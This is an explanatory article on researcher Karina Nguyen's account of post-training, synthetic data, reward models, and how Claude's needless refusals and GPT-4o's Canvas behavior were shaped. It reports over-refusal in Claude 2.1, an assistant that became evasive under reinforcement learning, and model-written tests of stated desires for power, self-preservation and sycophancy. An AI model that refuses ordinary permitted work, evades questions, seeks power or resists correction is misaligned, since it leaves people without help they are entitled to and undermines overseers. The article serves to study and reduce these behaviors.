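# Karina Nguyen on synthetic data and post-training as ways to shape model behavior

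## Nguyen's career and description of model behavior research

Karina Nguyen is an AI researcher and former product designer who worked on the chatbot Claude at Anthropic and then on ChatGPT at OpenAI. Nguyen's main subject is model behavior, or how a model responds and acts, including its tone, refusals, opinions, follow-up questions and use of tools. In talks and interviews, Nguyen argues that developers can write down the behavior they want, test for it and teach it to a model, and that other models can write most of the teaching material. Researchers call training examples, judgments and test prompts synthetic data when they come from a model instead of a person.

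Nguyen's argument grew out of building products. As a student at Berkeley, Nguyen used computer vision in human-rights investigations, and AI Engineer's *Karina Nguyen*, a conference biography, lists internships at Dropbox, Square and The New York Times. Anthropic rejected Nguyen's first application, then hired Nguyen as a front-end engineer and designer in 2022, when the company had about sixty or seventy employees. In a January 2025 interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Nguyen recalled building a version of Claude that worked inside the office chat program Slack, and then writing roughly the first 50,000 lines of the Claude.ai website without code review because there was nobody to review them.

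Nguyen moved into research because Claude was getting better at front-end code and looked likely to take over that job. According to AI Conference's *Karina Nguyen*, Nguyen's later work at Anthropic included honesty research and leading the training of Claude Instant 1.2. For the Claude 3 models of 2024, Nguyen was on a post-training team of ten or twelve people, worked mainly on Haiku, the smallest of the three, and wrote the model card, the public document that reports a model's test results. Nguyen left for OpenAI in May 2024 and led the research for Canvas, a shared writing and coding workspace in ChatGPT. By 2026 Nguyen had founded a company, Thoughtful, whose PostTrainBench tests whether AI agents can themselves improve language models.

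In May 2023 Nguyen published a newsletter essay titled "As much as I shape Claude, it seems to be shaping me too", with a subtitle about a new mandate for design and "inhabiting contradiction". "Things I learned at Anthropic" followed on 16 May 2024, along with the news of the move to OpenAI. Three days later, Nguyen published an essay on whether reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) counts as a safety feature or a capability. Nguyen called the split between the two counterproductive and added that aligning AI may have no definite end. On that view, someone who tunes a model's honesty or its refusals is doing both safety and product work in the same training run, and can't leave the trade-offs to another department.

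### How post-training works

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, trains it to predict the next word across a huge collection of writing. The resulting model is knowledgeable but has no settled character. In Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI researcher on why soft skills are the future of work* (2025), a podcast interview, Nguyen remarked that one can talk to almost any Reddit user through such a model. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the model into an assistant with particular habits and skills.

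Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. This works well for format and tone, but it gives the model little information about near misses because every example is a good response.

Preference pairs supply the missing contrast. A pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The usual formula turns the scores of responses A and B into the probability that a judge prefers A:

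$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so the reward model learns from whatever tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. If the preferred responses in the data are longer, the model starts giving longer responses higher scores, even if no one wanted that.

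The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. The grader can be the reward model, another language model with a list of criteria, or an ordinary program if the answer is checkable.

Synthetic data can be used at each of these points. A stronger model can write the example responses for supervised fine-tuning. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. A model can also write both responses in a preference pair and choose the better one according to written principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. In reinforcement learning, a model can create the tasks and grade the attempts. It can also write test prompts for the evaluations.

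Nguyen argues for working this way mostly because it is fast. Sampling from a model costs less than hiring people to write, and a product team can change its mind and have new training data soon after. In a Stanford lecture, *RL as a Co-Design of Product and Research* (2025), Nguyen also pointed out that the average human rater may like emojis and heavy formatting that the developers don't want, and that synthetic comparisons let developers aim for a different taste. This helps anyone who wants to steer a model, but it also means that the model is trained toward the taste of a small group of employees.

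Nguyen concedes that synthetic data has drawbacks. Synthetic examples tend to resemble each other, and a set that has collapsed into one pattern can hurt the model. Some subjects, including chemistry and biology, still need human experts. Nobody knows before launch how people will use a new feature, so the team has to shift its synthetic data toward what users actually ask. On the quality problem, Nguyen argues that if the examples are diverse, behavior training often needs so little data that a person can read through much of it.

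Nguyen went further in the podcast interview and denied that AI was running into a "data wall". There may be only one internet to pre-train on, but post-training can draw on an unlimited supply of tasks, such as searching the web or operating a computer. Nguyen thought the shortage was in evaluations hard enough to show progress. That seems right about tasks in general but less helpful for behavior, because tasks are only useful if somebody can say what a good attempt looks like, and that is most of the difficulty with tone or tact.

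### From specification to trained behavior

The work starts with a behavior specification, a written account of what the model should do in each kind of situation, including edge cases. In the podcast interview, Nguyen gave the example of Tasks, a ChatGPT feature that carries out requests on a schedule. Suppose a user asks for a reminder about lunch at eight the next morning. The specification has to define what the model should extract from that request, how to format the time, and what instruction the system will run at that time. If the model can also search the web and generate images, the specification needs rules for which tool to use for a given request, so it grows with each new tool.

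The next step is to write evaluations, which are repeatable tests of whether the model shows the behavior. At OpenAI, Nguyen asked product managers to fill in a spreadsheet with the current behavior, the ideal behavior and the reason for preferring it. Some evaluations are pass or fail. For example, if the user said 7 p.m., the scheduled time must be 7 p.m. When quality is a matter of degree, people compare several models' responses to the same prompt, and the team tracks how often they prefer the new model's response. Nguyen said the spreadsheets were sometimes used for testing and sometimes for training. Teams have to keep the test rows out of the training data, because a model trained on them may do well on those rows but not on other examples.

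Prompting comes before training because it takes few resources. The team writes detailed instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, to see how much of the behavior an existing model already produces. Nguyen has sometimes put this step before writing evaluations and sometimes after. The order probably matters less than the requirement that the prompted model do badly on the tests. If the model scores well with instructions alone, either the feature needs no training or the tests are too easy to guide training.

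If training is worthwhile, the team chooses whether to change the supervised examples, change the reward model, or add a new grader for reinforcement learning. It can then repeat the whole post-training run with the changed data, or save money by training the finished model a little further. A full repeat gives a cleaner comparison because the old and new models differ only in their data.

The comparison has to cover more than the target behavior, because teaching a model one thing can make it worse at another, which Nguyen calls "brain damage". The team therefore also tests general intelligence and looks for regressions. Staff then hunt for faults by hand in a "bug bash" before release. OpenAI first shipped Canvas and Tasks as separate beta models so the team could retrain on feedback without waiting for the next version of the main model. Tasks took about two months from start to launch.

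The hosts of Latent Space condensed this into a seven-step list that begins with a requirements document and funding and ends with shipping. Nguyen has said elsewhere that the process is messier in practice. An evaluation turns up a case nobody had thought of, the specification changes to cover it, and the new specification may require a different kind of training.

### "More an art than a science"

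When Lenny's Newsletter asked what people most misunderstand about how models are created, Nguyen answered, "Model training is more an art than a science." Nguyen explained this with a case of conflicting training data. Claude had learned from some examples that it has no physical body and from others how to set an alarm with a software tool. Each set of examples was reasonable by itself, but with both, Claude could end up refusing to set the alarm.

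Everything in that story can be measured. A test would confirm that the model refuses, and retraining with one of the datasets left out would show which of them causes the refusals. Nguyen compares the work to debugging software, where an engineer reproduces the fault, isolates the component that causes it, and repairs it without breaking the rest. Guessing where to look takes judgment, because a team can't retrain a model for every hypothesis. Nguyen recalled ending up with around seventy models during one project, each with its own oddities.

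Choosing values takes a different kind of judgment. Anthropic wanted Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Nguyen told Latent Space that the hardest part of behavioral design is that two such values can contradict each other. For example, when a writer asks for a scene with a convincing criminal, helpfulness conflicts with caution. Somebody has to break the abstract value down into scenarios and decide what the model should do in each. An evaluation can then test whether the model follows those decisions, but not whether the decisions were good.

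Taste can be partly measured. Nguyen's team worked with OpenAI's model designers to define what makes writing, such as an email, good, and turned those principles into a rubric for human graders. In the Stanford lecture, Nguyen proposed doing the same for science fiction, where the criteria might include a consistent world and developing characters. A rubric makes grading repeatable, but a high score means only that the text has the qualities the rubric lists. Nguyen therefore also recommends playing with the model, because people notice strange habits that no test was designed to catch. Nguyen treats odd replies as a concern only when they form a consistent pattern.

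Even benchmark scores need careful interpretation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude 3's scores varied so much between runs that the team averaged five runs. Nguyen also said that Claude did poorly on a Stanford benchmark because the testers had prompted it incorrectly. Claude 2 is perhaps the best evidence for the "art" view. Users praised its writing and personality, but Anthropic had intended neither, and the team did not know at first how to produce them on purpose.

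### Two routes to a product

In the Stanford lecture, Nguyen described two ways research turns into a product. In one, a team has a model with an unfamiliar capability and needs to find a familiar form for it. Claude, for example, became able to read about 100,000 tokens at once, enough for a whole book. Anthropic could have used this for an endless chat, but chose file upload because people already understood it. OpenAI faced a similar question with o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Waiting minutes for a reply is dull, so the team had the model stream its thoughts while it reasoned.

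In the other route, the team starts with a conviction about how the model should behave, then makes it behave that way. Nguyen put Canvas and the effort to stop Claude from refusing harmless requests in this category. Claude in Slack, built around a 2022 vision of the model as a virtual teammate, also belongs here.

The two routes differ more in their starting point than in their methods. Nguyen said that streaming o1-preview's thoughts also took training. One of the lecture's examples of the second route, a Claude feature that titles each conversation in the user's own style, used prompting instead. Nguyen told Lenny's Newsletter that the system showed the model the user's five latest conversations and asked it to describe the style. A desired behavior therefore doesn't always need new training, and a team can find out whether it does by testing a prompted baseline. For model behavior as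 a discipline, the second route is more demanding because a team has to be able to say what it wants before any model does it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the character of a model

Nguyen thinks that a model's personality reflects the people who make it. Claude came across as "a librarian", nerdy and careful, which Nguyen attributed to the craft that Anthropic's staff put into small decisions, such as whether the model should ask a follow-up question or how to respond ethically in a given situation. Nguyen compared creating a persona to creating a video game character, since both start from core principles. This was easier for Claude than for ChatGPT, Nguyen found, because honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness were already part of Anthropic's mission.

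Nguyen saw OpenAI as more willing to take product risks and more open to bottom-up ideas, and Anthropic as stricter about priorities. Canvas began as a pitch Nguyen made within about a month of joining OpenAI. The day-to-day research at the two companies felt more similar than different to Nguyen.

Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us*, a commentary from outside both companies, contrasts them more sharply. It compares OpenAI to a parent who teaches a child rules and manners, and Anthropic to one who asks what kind of person the child is becoming. Nguyen's recollections only partly support this contrast. Anthropic did care about character, but it also had a commercial reason to push for honesty in Claude 3, because business customers wanted fewer hallucinations. And when Nguyen worked at OpenAI, it had its own model design team, which included writers.

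Nguyen made the comparison while working at OpenAI and had last worked at Anthropic in the spring of 2024. Nguyen's evidence that a company's habits produce its model's personality also came from just two companies, which differed in many other ways. Anthropic's staffing of character work, which matters most to this comparison, has since changed. Nguyen remembered no dedicated character team there until around Claude 3, only individuals such as Amanda Askell, whom Nguyen worked with. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it.

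## Correcting needless refusals in Claude with targeted preference data

Claude 2.1 refused many requests that sounded harmful but weren't, a problem researchers call over-refusal. For example, a user who wanted help with a science fiction novel about a surveillance system could get an ethical objection instead of an outline. Nguyen used over-refusal as the main worked example in the Stanford lecture. Claude 2.0, the previous version, had refused fewer harmless requests, so Nguyen and the rest of the team knew the problem was fixable and had a version to compare against.

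### Tracing refusals to the training data

The refusals couldn't be traced to a single dataset, so the team sorted them into categories. Claude refused some plainly harmless prompts. It also refused some requests for fiction, such as a dialogue between two characters planning a heist. Sometimes it assumed a bad motive that the user didn't have. The oddest refusals concerned Claude's own abilities. It said it couldn't see a user's notes even when it had a tool for viewing them, and it said it couldn't read documents when someone had attached a long one.

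Nguyen suspected that those last cases came from the self-knowledge data, the examples that teach a model what it is. Excessive caution doesn't explain them, because reading a user's notes doesn't sound dangerous. The self-knowledge data includes the examples about having no physical body that Nguyen blamed for Claude's refusal to set an alarm. These examples are accurate, and they are useful when someone invites Claude to lunch, but a model trained on them can learn to decline anything that people do with their hands.

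The right fix depends on why Claude refuses. Training Claude to be bolder would do little to stop it from refusing to set an alarm, and might make it worse at refusing dangerous requests. It would be better to rewrite the misleading examples, or to add some in which Claude mentions that it has no body and sets the alarm anyway. Nguyen attributed the fiction refusals instead to the balance between the data that teaches harmlessness and the data that teaches helpfulness, which can be wrong even when each example is fine.

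Nguyen said the alarm refusal "maybe" came from self-knowledge data. This hypothesis is plausible, but the lecture includes no experiment in which removing that data fixed the problem.

### Deciding what Claude should do instead

The team also had to decide how Claude should respond instead of refusing needlessly. Their main principle was that Claude should give a request the most charitable reading that isn't harmful. Someone who asks for a heist dialogue is probably writing a story, so Claude should write the dialogue.

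The team also wanted to change how Claude refused requests it had good reason to refuse. They borrowed from nonviolent communication, a method for handling conflict without blame. They wanted Claude to speak in the first person and take responsibility for the refusal instead of telling users what is wrong with them. Claude should also acknowledge that a refusal may be annoying and ask whether the user would accept a change that would bring the request within its limits. This requires the model to recognize its limits, which Nguyen considered another thing post-training has to teach.

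It helps to measure progress on these two goals separately. A model can learn to refuse graciously but still refuse to write the heist dialogue, and users may find it more pleasant without getting any more help. Tests of over-refusal measure only whether the model helped, so the tone of the remaining refusals needs a separate check.

### Building the tests

The team started with prompts that users had reported or staff had collected by hand. These show what bothers people, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed. Nguyen therefore also recommended having a model write varied prompts near the border between harmful and harmless, especially what the team called "edgy" creative writing. A model can produce hundreds of these quickly, and the border is where a small change in training is most likely to change the answer.

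Two public datasets completed the set. XSTest contains about two hundred prompts that are not malicious but may look it. Every refusal counts as an error, so a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, including ambiguous requests, political discussions and abrupt changes of topic. According to Anthropic's Claude 3 model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), it includes toxic conversations as well as ordinary ones. A good model should therefore refuse most of the toxic requests in WildChat and few of the others.

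Anthropic counted refusals in two ways. It gave another model a few graded examples and had it judge each response, and it used string matching to search for phrases that typically occur in refusals. String matching takes little compute and is consistent, but it can miss a refusal that is worded unusually, or flag a helpful answer in which a fictional character says "I can't do that". The model grader can handle such cases, but it also makes mistakes.

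### Preference pairs that differ in one feature

In the lecture, Nguyen presented the comparison with Claude 2.0, the principles and the refusal categories as the team's work on Claude, and the model card confirms the use of user reports, XSTest and WildChat. But Nguyen called the training methods a general approach and "not particularly" what had happened with Claude. A moment later Nguyen said that "at that time" the work was more a matter of applying constitutional AI to anti-refusal principles, which seems to refer to Claude. The model card confirms that Anthropic trained Claude 3 with constitutional AI, but it doesn't describe the preference data that changed the refusals. The method below is therefore Nguyen's recommendation, and Claude 3's training may or may not have followed it closely.

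Nguyen advises reading and cleaning the data first. A team can then collect human feedback aimed at the problem, or avoid that expense by having a model generate preference pairs. Nguyen prefers that the two responses in a pair differ in only one feature, and warns against the easiest method, which is to take one response from model A and one from model B and always label B's as better. The models differ in many ways at once, so the reward model may learn from a difference that nobody cares about.

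This is because, in the formula for reward models, the probability that a judge prefers B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(B) - r(A).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model looks at only two features, how charitably a response reads the request and how long it is:

$$r = w_1 \times \text{charity} + w_2 \times \text{length}$$

Training has to find the weights w1 and w2. Now suppose that in every pair, B exceeds A by 1 in charity and by 2 in length. The difference in score is then w1 + 2 × w2, and any weights that make this sum equal 3 predict a 95% preference for B. They fit the data equally well, but they disagree about a new pair in which one response is more charitable by 1 and both have the same length:

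| Weights (charity, length) | Score margin in the training pairs | Chance of preferring the more charitable response at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 95% |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 73% |
| (-1, 2) | 3 | 27% |

The last reward model penalizes charity, but it ranks every training pair correctly because the reward for extra length always outweighs the penalty. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, since all three models rank them the same way.

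Of these solutions, ordinary training would favor the one that gives length twice as much weight as charity, if both weights start at zero, because it changes each weight in proportion to how much that feature differs within the pairs. It would reach a margin of 3 with weights of 0.6 for charity and 1.2 for length. The resulting model does reward charity, but it rewards an extra unit of length twice as much as an extra unit of charity. Reinforcement learning against it could make Claude long-winded without stopping the refusals.

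If the two responses have equal length, the length term disappears from the difference. A margin of 3 then requires w1 = 3, and the pairs have no effect on the weight on length. A real reward model has a huge number of weights and no neat list of features, but the same ambiguity arises whenever two properties of the responses always change together.

Preference pairs that differ in only one feature are easier to make for some behaviors than for others. To teach Claude to refuse without judging the user, a model can rewrite the same refusal with "I" in place of "you" and change nothing else. But writing the requested heist dialogue may take a page, while a refusal takes two sentences, so length, vocabulary and format all change along with the decision to help. Balancing the data is probably the next best option, for example by including pairs where a short, useful answer is preferred to a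 long, lecturing refusal, so that length no longer predicts the label.

### Labels from a written constitution

In constitutional AI, a model decides which response in each pair is better according to written principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in five steps. People or a model first write many questions that probe a behavior, and a second model writes two responses to each. The developers then give a feedback model the question, both responses and one principle, laid out as a multiple-choice problem with options A and B. They train a reward model on the feedback model's answers and use that reward model for reinforcement learning.

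The labels are probabilities rather than verdicts. If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.4 and option B 0.1, the developers scale these to add up to 1, giving 0.8 and 0.2. The reward model fits this label exactly when it scores A about 1.4 points higher than B. A label near one half corresponds to almost no difference in score, so doubtful cases have less influence. For one set of harmlessness comparisons, Kundu and colleagues clamped all the probabilities to the range from 40 to 60%, because this had produced better and more robust behavior in earlier work.

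For over-refusal, the principle could be to prefer the response based on the more charitable interpretation of the request. A person writes this principle once, and the feedback model can apply it to any number of pairs. But the model's own biases also affect its labels. If it tends to favor longer responses, the labels will be skewed toward them, so synthetic labels still require controlled pairs.

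Nguyen is one of this paper's many coauthors. Its contribution statement credits Sandipan Kundu with most of the experiments and mentions no specific task for Nguyen, so the paper is better evidence about the method Nguyen worked with than about Nguyen's own ideas. The experiments, on models that are now several generations old, tested how specific the principles have to be. One constitution had four principles for each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation, and self-replication; risk-seeking; and a model's insistence on an identity of its own. The other had nine general principles, which all amounted to doing what is best for humanity.

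To test the resulting reward models, Kundu and colleagues used questions from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an earlier paper by Ethan Perez, Nguyen and others. Language models had also written the tests for that project, which covered hundreds of categories and found models that said they wanted power or told users what they wanted to hear, a habit called sycophancy. A typical item asks whether the model would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to suit its own goals, with "no" as the harmless answer and "yes" as the risky one. The researchers took nine such datasets, including one on identity that they had created themselves, and counted how often a reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score. Most of the datasets had 1,000 items.

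In one of their comparisons, which is close to Nguyen's advice about changing one thing at a time, they trained two reward models on the same questions and response pairs and varied only the principles behind the labels. The targeted principles worked slightly better. The general ones came close on several traits, but on identity they led to the harmless choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also effective only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On ordinary harmful language, that model beat one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

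The reinforcement learning results are most relevant to Claude 2.1. The researchers trained one assistant using a reward model trained on 97,706 comparisons, all labeled by AI under the general principles. After about 250 training steps, the assistant became evasive. When asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, it replied that it wasn't designed to give advice on such questions and suggested asking a human expert. For another assistant, the researchers added the same number of human comparisons about helpfulness to the reward model's data. That assistant answered the question, stayed helpful, and was nearly as harmless as a model trained under Anthropic's regular constitution.

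An automatic harmfulness score rated the evasive assistant the safest of the three, but human raters, whom the researchers had told to mark down evasion when both responses were harmless, scored it lower as training went on. A team using only the automatic score would have picked the least useful assistant. The model-written tests also failed to reveal evasion. Assistants trained on the general principles answered "no" to almost every question about what they would say, including questions on politics and religion, and the researchers had to read full responses to find out that the models were declining to state any opinion.

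Outside readers have mostly taken the paper as support for using specific principles where developers want control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" based on its training data, and that the resulting bias is hard to see before release. The feedback model also has to interpret "charitable", though that word is narrower. *C3AI* (2025) adds that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. A developer therefore can't assume that a principle about reading requests charitably will make Claude do so, and has to count refusals to check.

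### Refusals in Claude 3 and later models

On XSTest, Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the prompts, while Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, refused 9%. The test has about two hundred prompts, so needless refusals fell from roughly 70 to 18, a drop far too large to be chance. On WildChat, Anthropic reported that the Claude 3 models refused harmless prompts much less often than the Claude 2 models and still recognized real harm. Anthropic's internal test is weaker evidence because it consisted of prompts that Claude 2.1 had tended to refuse, so almost any different model would have done better on it.

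It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better preference data. The Claude 3 models differed from Claude 2.1 in much more than their refusal training. Opus also made fewer mistakes on XSTest than the two smaller Claude 3 models, and the model card suggests that Opus better understood why the prompts were harmless, so some of the gain probably came from a more capable model. Retraining Claude 2.1 with only the refusal data changed would have settled the question, but the model card reports no such experiment.

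The model card also describes a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training a model to be more helpful can make it more willing to share dangerous information, while putting too much weight on harmlessness can leave it unwilling to share anything. If a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays fixed, making it more cautious reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals. Improving that ability can reduce both errors. This seems to have happened a few months later, when Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made fewer incorrect refusals and more correct ones than Opus.

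By late 2025, Claude models rarely refused benign requests in Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The increase came mainly from prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. These figures come from a different test than XSTest, so they can't be compared with the 9% for Claude 3 Opus.

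Anthropic's 2026 system cards report similar results. In June, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, and in July it placed Opus 5 among the recent models that refuse the fewest benign requests. The trade-off still appears in cybersecurity, where Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on one set of coding tests but also refused more harmless ones.

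Many needless refusals now have a cause that preference data can't fix. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. These include classifiers, separate programs that can block a request even if the model would answer it. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses because it had deliberately chosen a wide safety margin for a model that was better at cyber tasks. These classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

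Developers can adjust such a classifier without retraining the model behind it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm.

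## Teaching GPT-4o to work in Canvas with a stronger model's outputs

The Canvas team at OpenAI had to invent how ChatGPT would work on a shared document with its user, because ChatGPT had never done so before. Anthropic, by contrast, could compare against an earlier Claude that refused less when it set out to reduce Claude's needless refusals. The Canvas team then taught the new behavior to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, with examples that a stronger model had written.

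### What GPT-4o had to learn

Canvas opened a document in a separate window next to the chat. The user could type in it, select a passage and ask about it, or restore an earlier version. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing canvas* (3 October 2024), lists buttons that made ChatGPT shorten the text, change its reading level or look for bugs in code. Nguyen told Lenny's Newsletter that the project took four or five months. The idea went back to 2022, but Nguyen thought models such as Claude 1.3 hadn't been able to edit well enough.

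GPT-4o first had to learn when to open Canvas. It should open Canvas when asked to write a blog post about the history of coffee beans, since the user will probably want to revise the result. If someone wants help cooking a new recipe for dinner, an answer in the chat is enough. For coding requests, GPT-4o could also run Python itself instead of writing code into a document.

With a document open, GPT-4o had to choose between editing a passage and rewriting everything. If a user wants the second paragraph to sound friendlier, the model has to find that paragraph and replace only that. For the launch, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to make targeted edits when the user had selected some text, and otherwise to favor rewrites. Nguyen said that rewrites were better at that stage, and that the team later used feedback to adjust when the model did each.

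GPT-4o also had to comment on a text as a copy editor would. It had to choose which passages to comment on, attach each comment to the right place and write something useful.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On 28 May, less than two years after launching Canvas, it removed the feature from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Special blocks inside the chat now handle writing and code, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Paying users could keep using Canvas through older models for a while, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026). Some users wanted Canvas back. One argued in *Canvas again*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that it had kept the accepted text separate from the discussion and discarded ideas in the chat.

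Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* that OpenAI announced ChatGPT Space, in which people and AI edit the same pages, at the end of September. It had reached Plus subscribers by late November, according to Barlow (2026) in *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI's answer to Google Docs*. OpenAI therefore still offers a shared document after Canvas, though not in the form that Nguyen's team trained GPT-4o to use.

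### Distillation from o1-preview

The teacher was the reasoning model o1-preview. The word "distillation" has two meanings, which Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from a course on post-training, keeps apart. In the technical sense, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k and p(k) is the student's, training reduces this sum at each position in the text:

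$$-\sum_k q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

In the looser and now more common sense, the student trains on text that the teacher generated. The sum then reduces to a single term, -log p(u), where u is the token the teacher generated. Suppose that, when criticizing a sentence, the teacher gives "vague" a probability of 60% and "unclear" 40%. Distillation in the technical sense trains the student on both probabilities. In the looser sense, each example includes only one of the words, so the student needs many examples to learn that the other was nearly as good.

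OpenAI describes "distilling outputs" from o1-preview, which suggests distillation in the looser sense of supervised fine-tuning on example responses generated by another model.

Nguyen told Lenny's Newsletter how the team made the examples of comments. It simulated a conversation in which a user asks for a document on some subject, and had o1 write the document. It then added a message from the simulated user asking for a critique, and used the resulting critiques to teach GPT-4o to comment on specific parts of a document. The team could repeat this with new subjects as often as it liked, without hiring writers or editors.

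A reasoning model is a sensible teacher for this task because it can spend a long time looking for weak points, while GPT-4o has to comment right away. Training on the finished comments gives GPT-4o some of the benefit without the wait. But those comments don't show how the teacher found the faults, so GPT-4o may learn what a good comment looks like better than it learns where one is needed. The procedure also produces critiques of documents that a strong model wrote, while people's own drafts have other problems, such as spelling mistakes or an argument that stops halfway. The beta release helped with this because the team could see what users brought to Canvas.

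Lambert points out another weakness of training on a teacher's text. The student always continues the teacher's writing during training, but it continues its own writing in use. One odd word can put it in a situation its training never covered, where another mistake is more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length, so doubling a document's length quadruples the error. This result comes from research on imitation learning, and Lambert offers it only as an analogy for language models. If the analogy holds, the problem matters more for rewriting a long document than for writing a short comment.

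Many developers now use on-policy distillation to reduce this problem. The student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes create. The worst-case error then grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### What the percentages measure

OpenAI tracked the training with more than 20 automated evaluations. To evaluate the model's decisions about opening Canvas, product managers and model designers thought up conversations and labeled each by whether Canvas should open. OpenAI compared the trained model with ordinary GPT-4o prompted with detailed instructions but no worked examples (zero-shot prompting).

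| Behavior | Result for the trained model | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening Canvas for writing | 83% | Automated |
| Opening Canvas for code | 94% | Automated |
| Making targeted edits | 18% better than the prompted GPT-4o | Automated |
| Accuracy of comments | 30% better than the prompted GPT-4o | Human ratings |
| Quality of comments | 16% better than the prompted GPT-4o | Human ratings |

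The launch post doesn't specify whether the 18% is a difference in percentage points or a relative improvement. If the prompted model had made the right kind of edit half the time, the trained model would have reached 68% on the first reading and 59% on the second. The two figures for comments are ambiguous in the same way.

The figures of 83% for writing and 94% for code could be the share of all decisions that were correct, or only the share of suitable prompts on which Canvas opened. OpenAI wrote that for writing it prioritized opening Canvas when appropriate, at the expense of keeping it closed when it should. For code, it deliberately made the model reluctant to open Canvas, to avoid disrupting its heaviest users. If the figures counted only suitable prompts, this reluctance should have lowered the code figure, yet that figure is the higher one. Overall accuracy therefore seems the more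 likely meaning, although it may also be easier to recognize when a coding request needs Canvas.

The difference matters because the more accurate model isn't always the one a developer wants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team tests two models on 100 prompts that need Canvas and 100 that don't:

| Model | Opens Canvas when needed | Opens Canvas when not needed | Correct decisions out of 200 |
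|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 160 (80%) |
| B | 70 | 5 | 165 (82.5%) |

Model B is more accurate, but model A suits OpenAI's priority for writing because it misses only 10 of the prompts that need Canvas, while B misses 30. For code, B is the better choice because it rarely opens Canvas when users don't want it. Compared with B, A misses 20 fewer openings but opens Canvas needlessly 25 more times, so A is better if a missed opening is more than 1.25 times as bad as a needless one.

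That threshold depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that only 100 out of every 1,000 real requests need Canvas, and that both models behave as they did in the test. Model A would open Canvas 360 times, 270 of them needlessly, while Model B would open it 115 times, 45 of them needlessly. Choosing A would now make sense only if a missed opening were more than 11 times as bad as a needless one. A developer can't work out how often users will see an unwanted window from a single score like 83% without also knowing the rates of both kinds of error and the mix of prompts.

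### Training compared with prompting

OpenAI concluded that synthetic training made GPT-4o's responses and behavior significantly better than zero-shot prompting with detailed instructions. The results support this, at least for the prompt OpenAI used. OpenAI warns in the launch post that the baseline was very sensitive to the prompt's wording, and that a different prompt might have done equally badly but made different mistakes. Including several good comments as examples in the prompt might also have brought the baseline closer to the trained model.

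The results don't show that synthetic data is better than human data, because OpenAI reported no comparison between them. To compare them, the team could have trained two copies of GPT-4o on the same documents, one with comments by professional editors and the other with comments by o1-preview, and had raters judge the results without knowing which was which. Testing o1-preview itself in Canvas would also have helped show how much of its ability GPT-4o had picked up.

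Nguyen told the Stanford audience that the team had post-trained the Canvas model "purely on synthetic data", and OpenAI wrote that it hadn't relied on human-generated data. Both statements are about the training examples. People still wrote the specification, labeled the conversations for the opening tests and rated the comments. Training also started from GPT-4o, which was already a finished assistant. Canvas is therefore good evidence that a team can add a new set of behaviors to such an assistant without paying people to write examples, but people still had to decide what to teach and judge whether it had worked.

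### Why Nguyen prefers synthetic data

Nguyen's main argument for synthetic data is speed. Speed mattered in Canvas because researchers and engineers worked together from the start, and the engineers needed an up-to-date model to build around.

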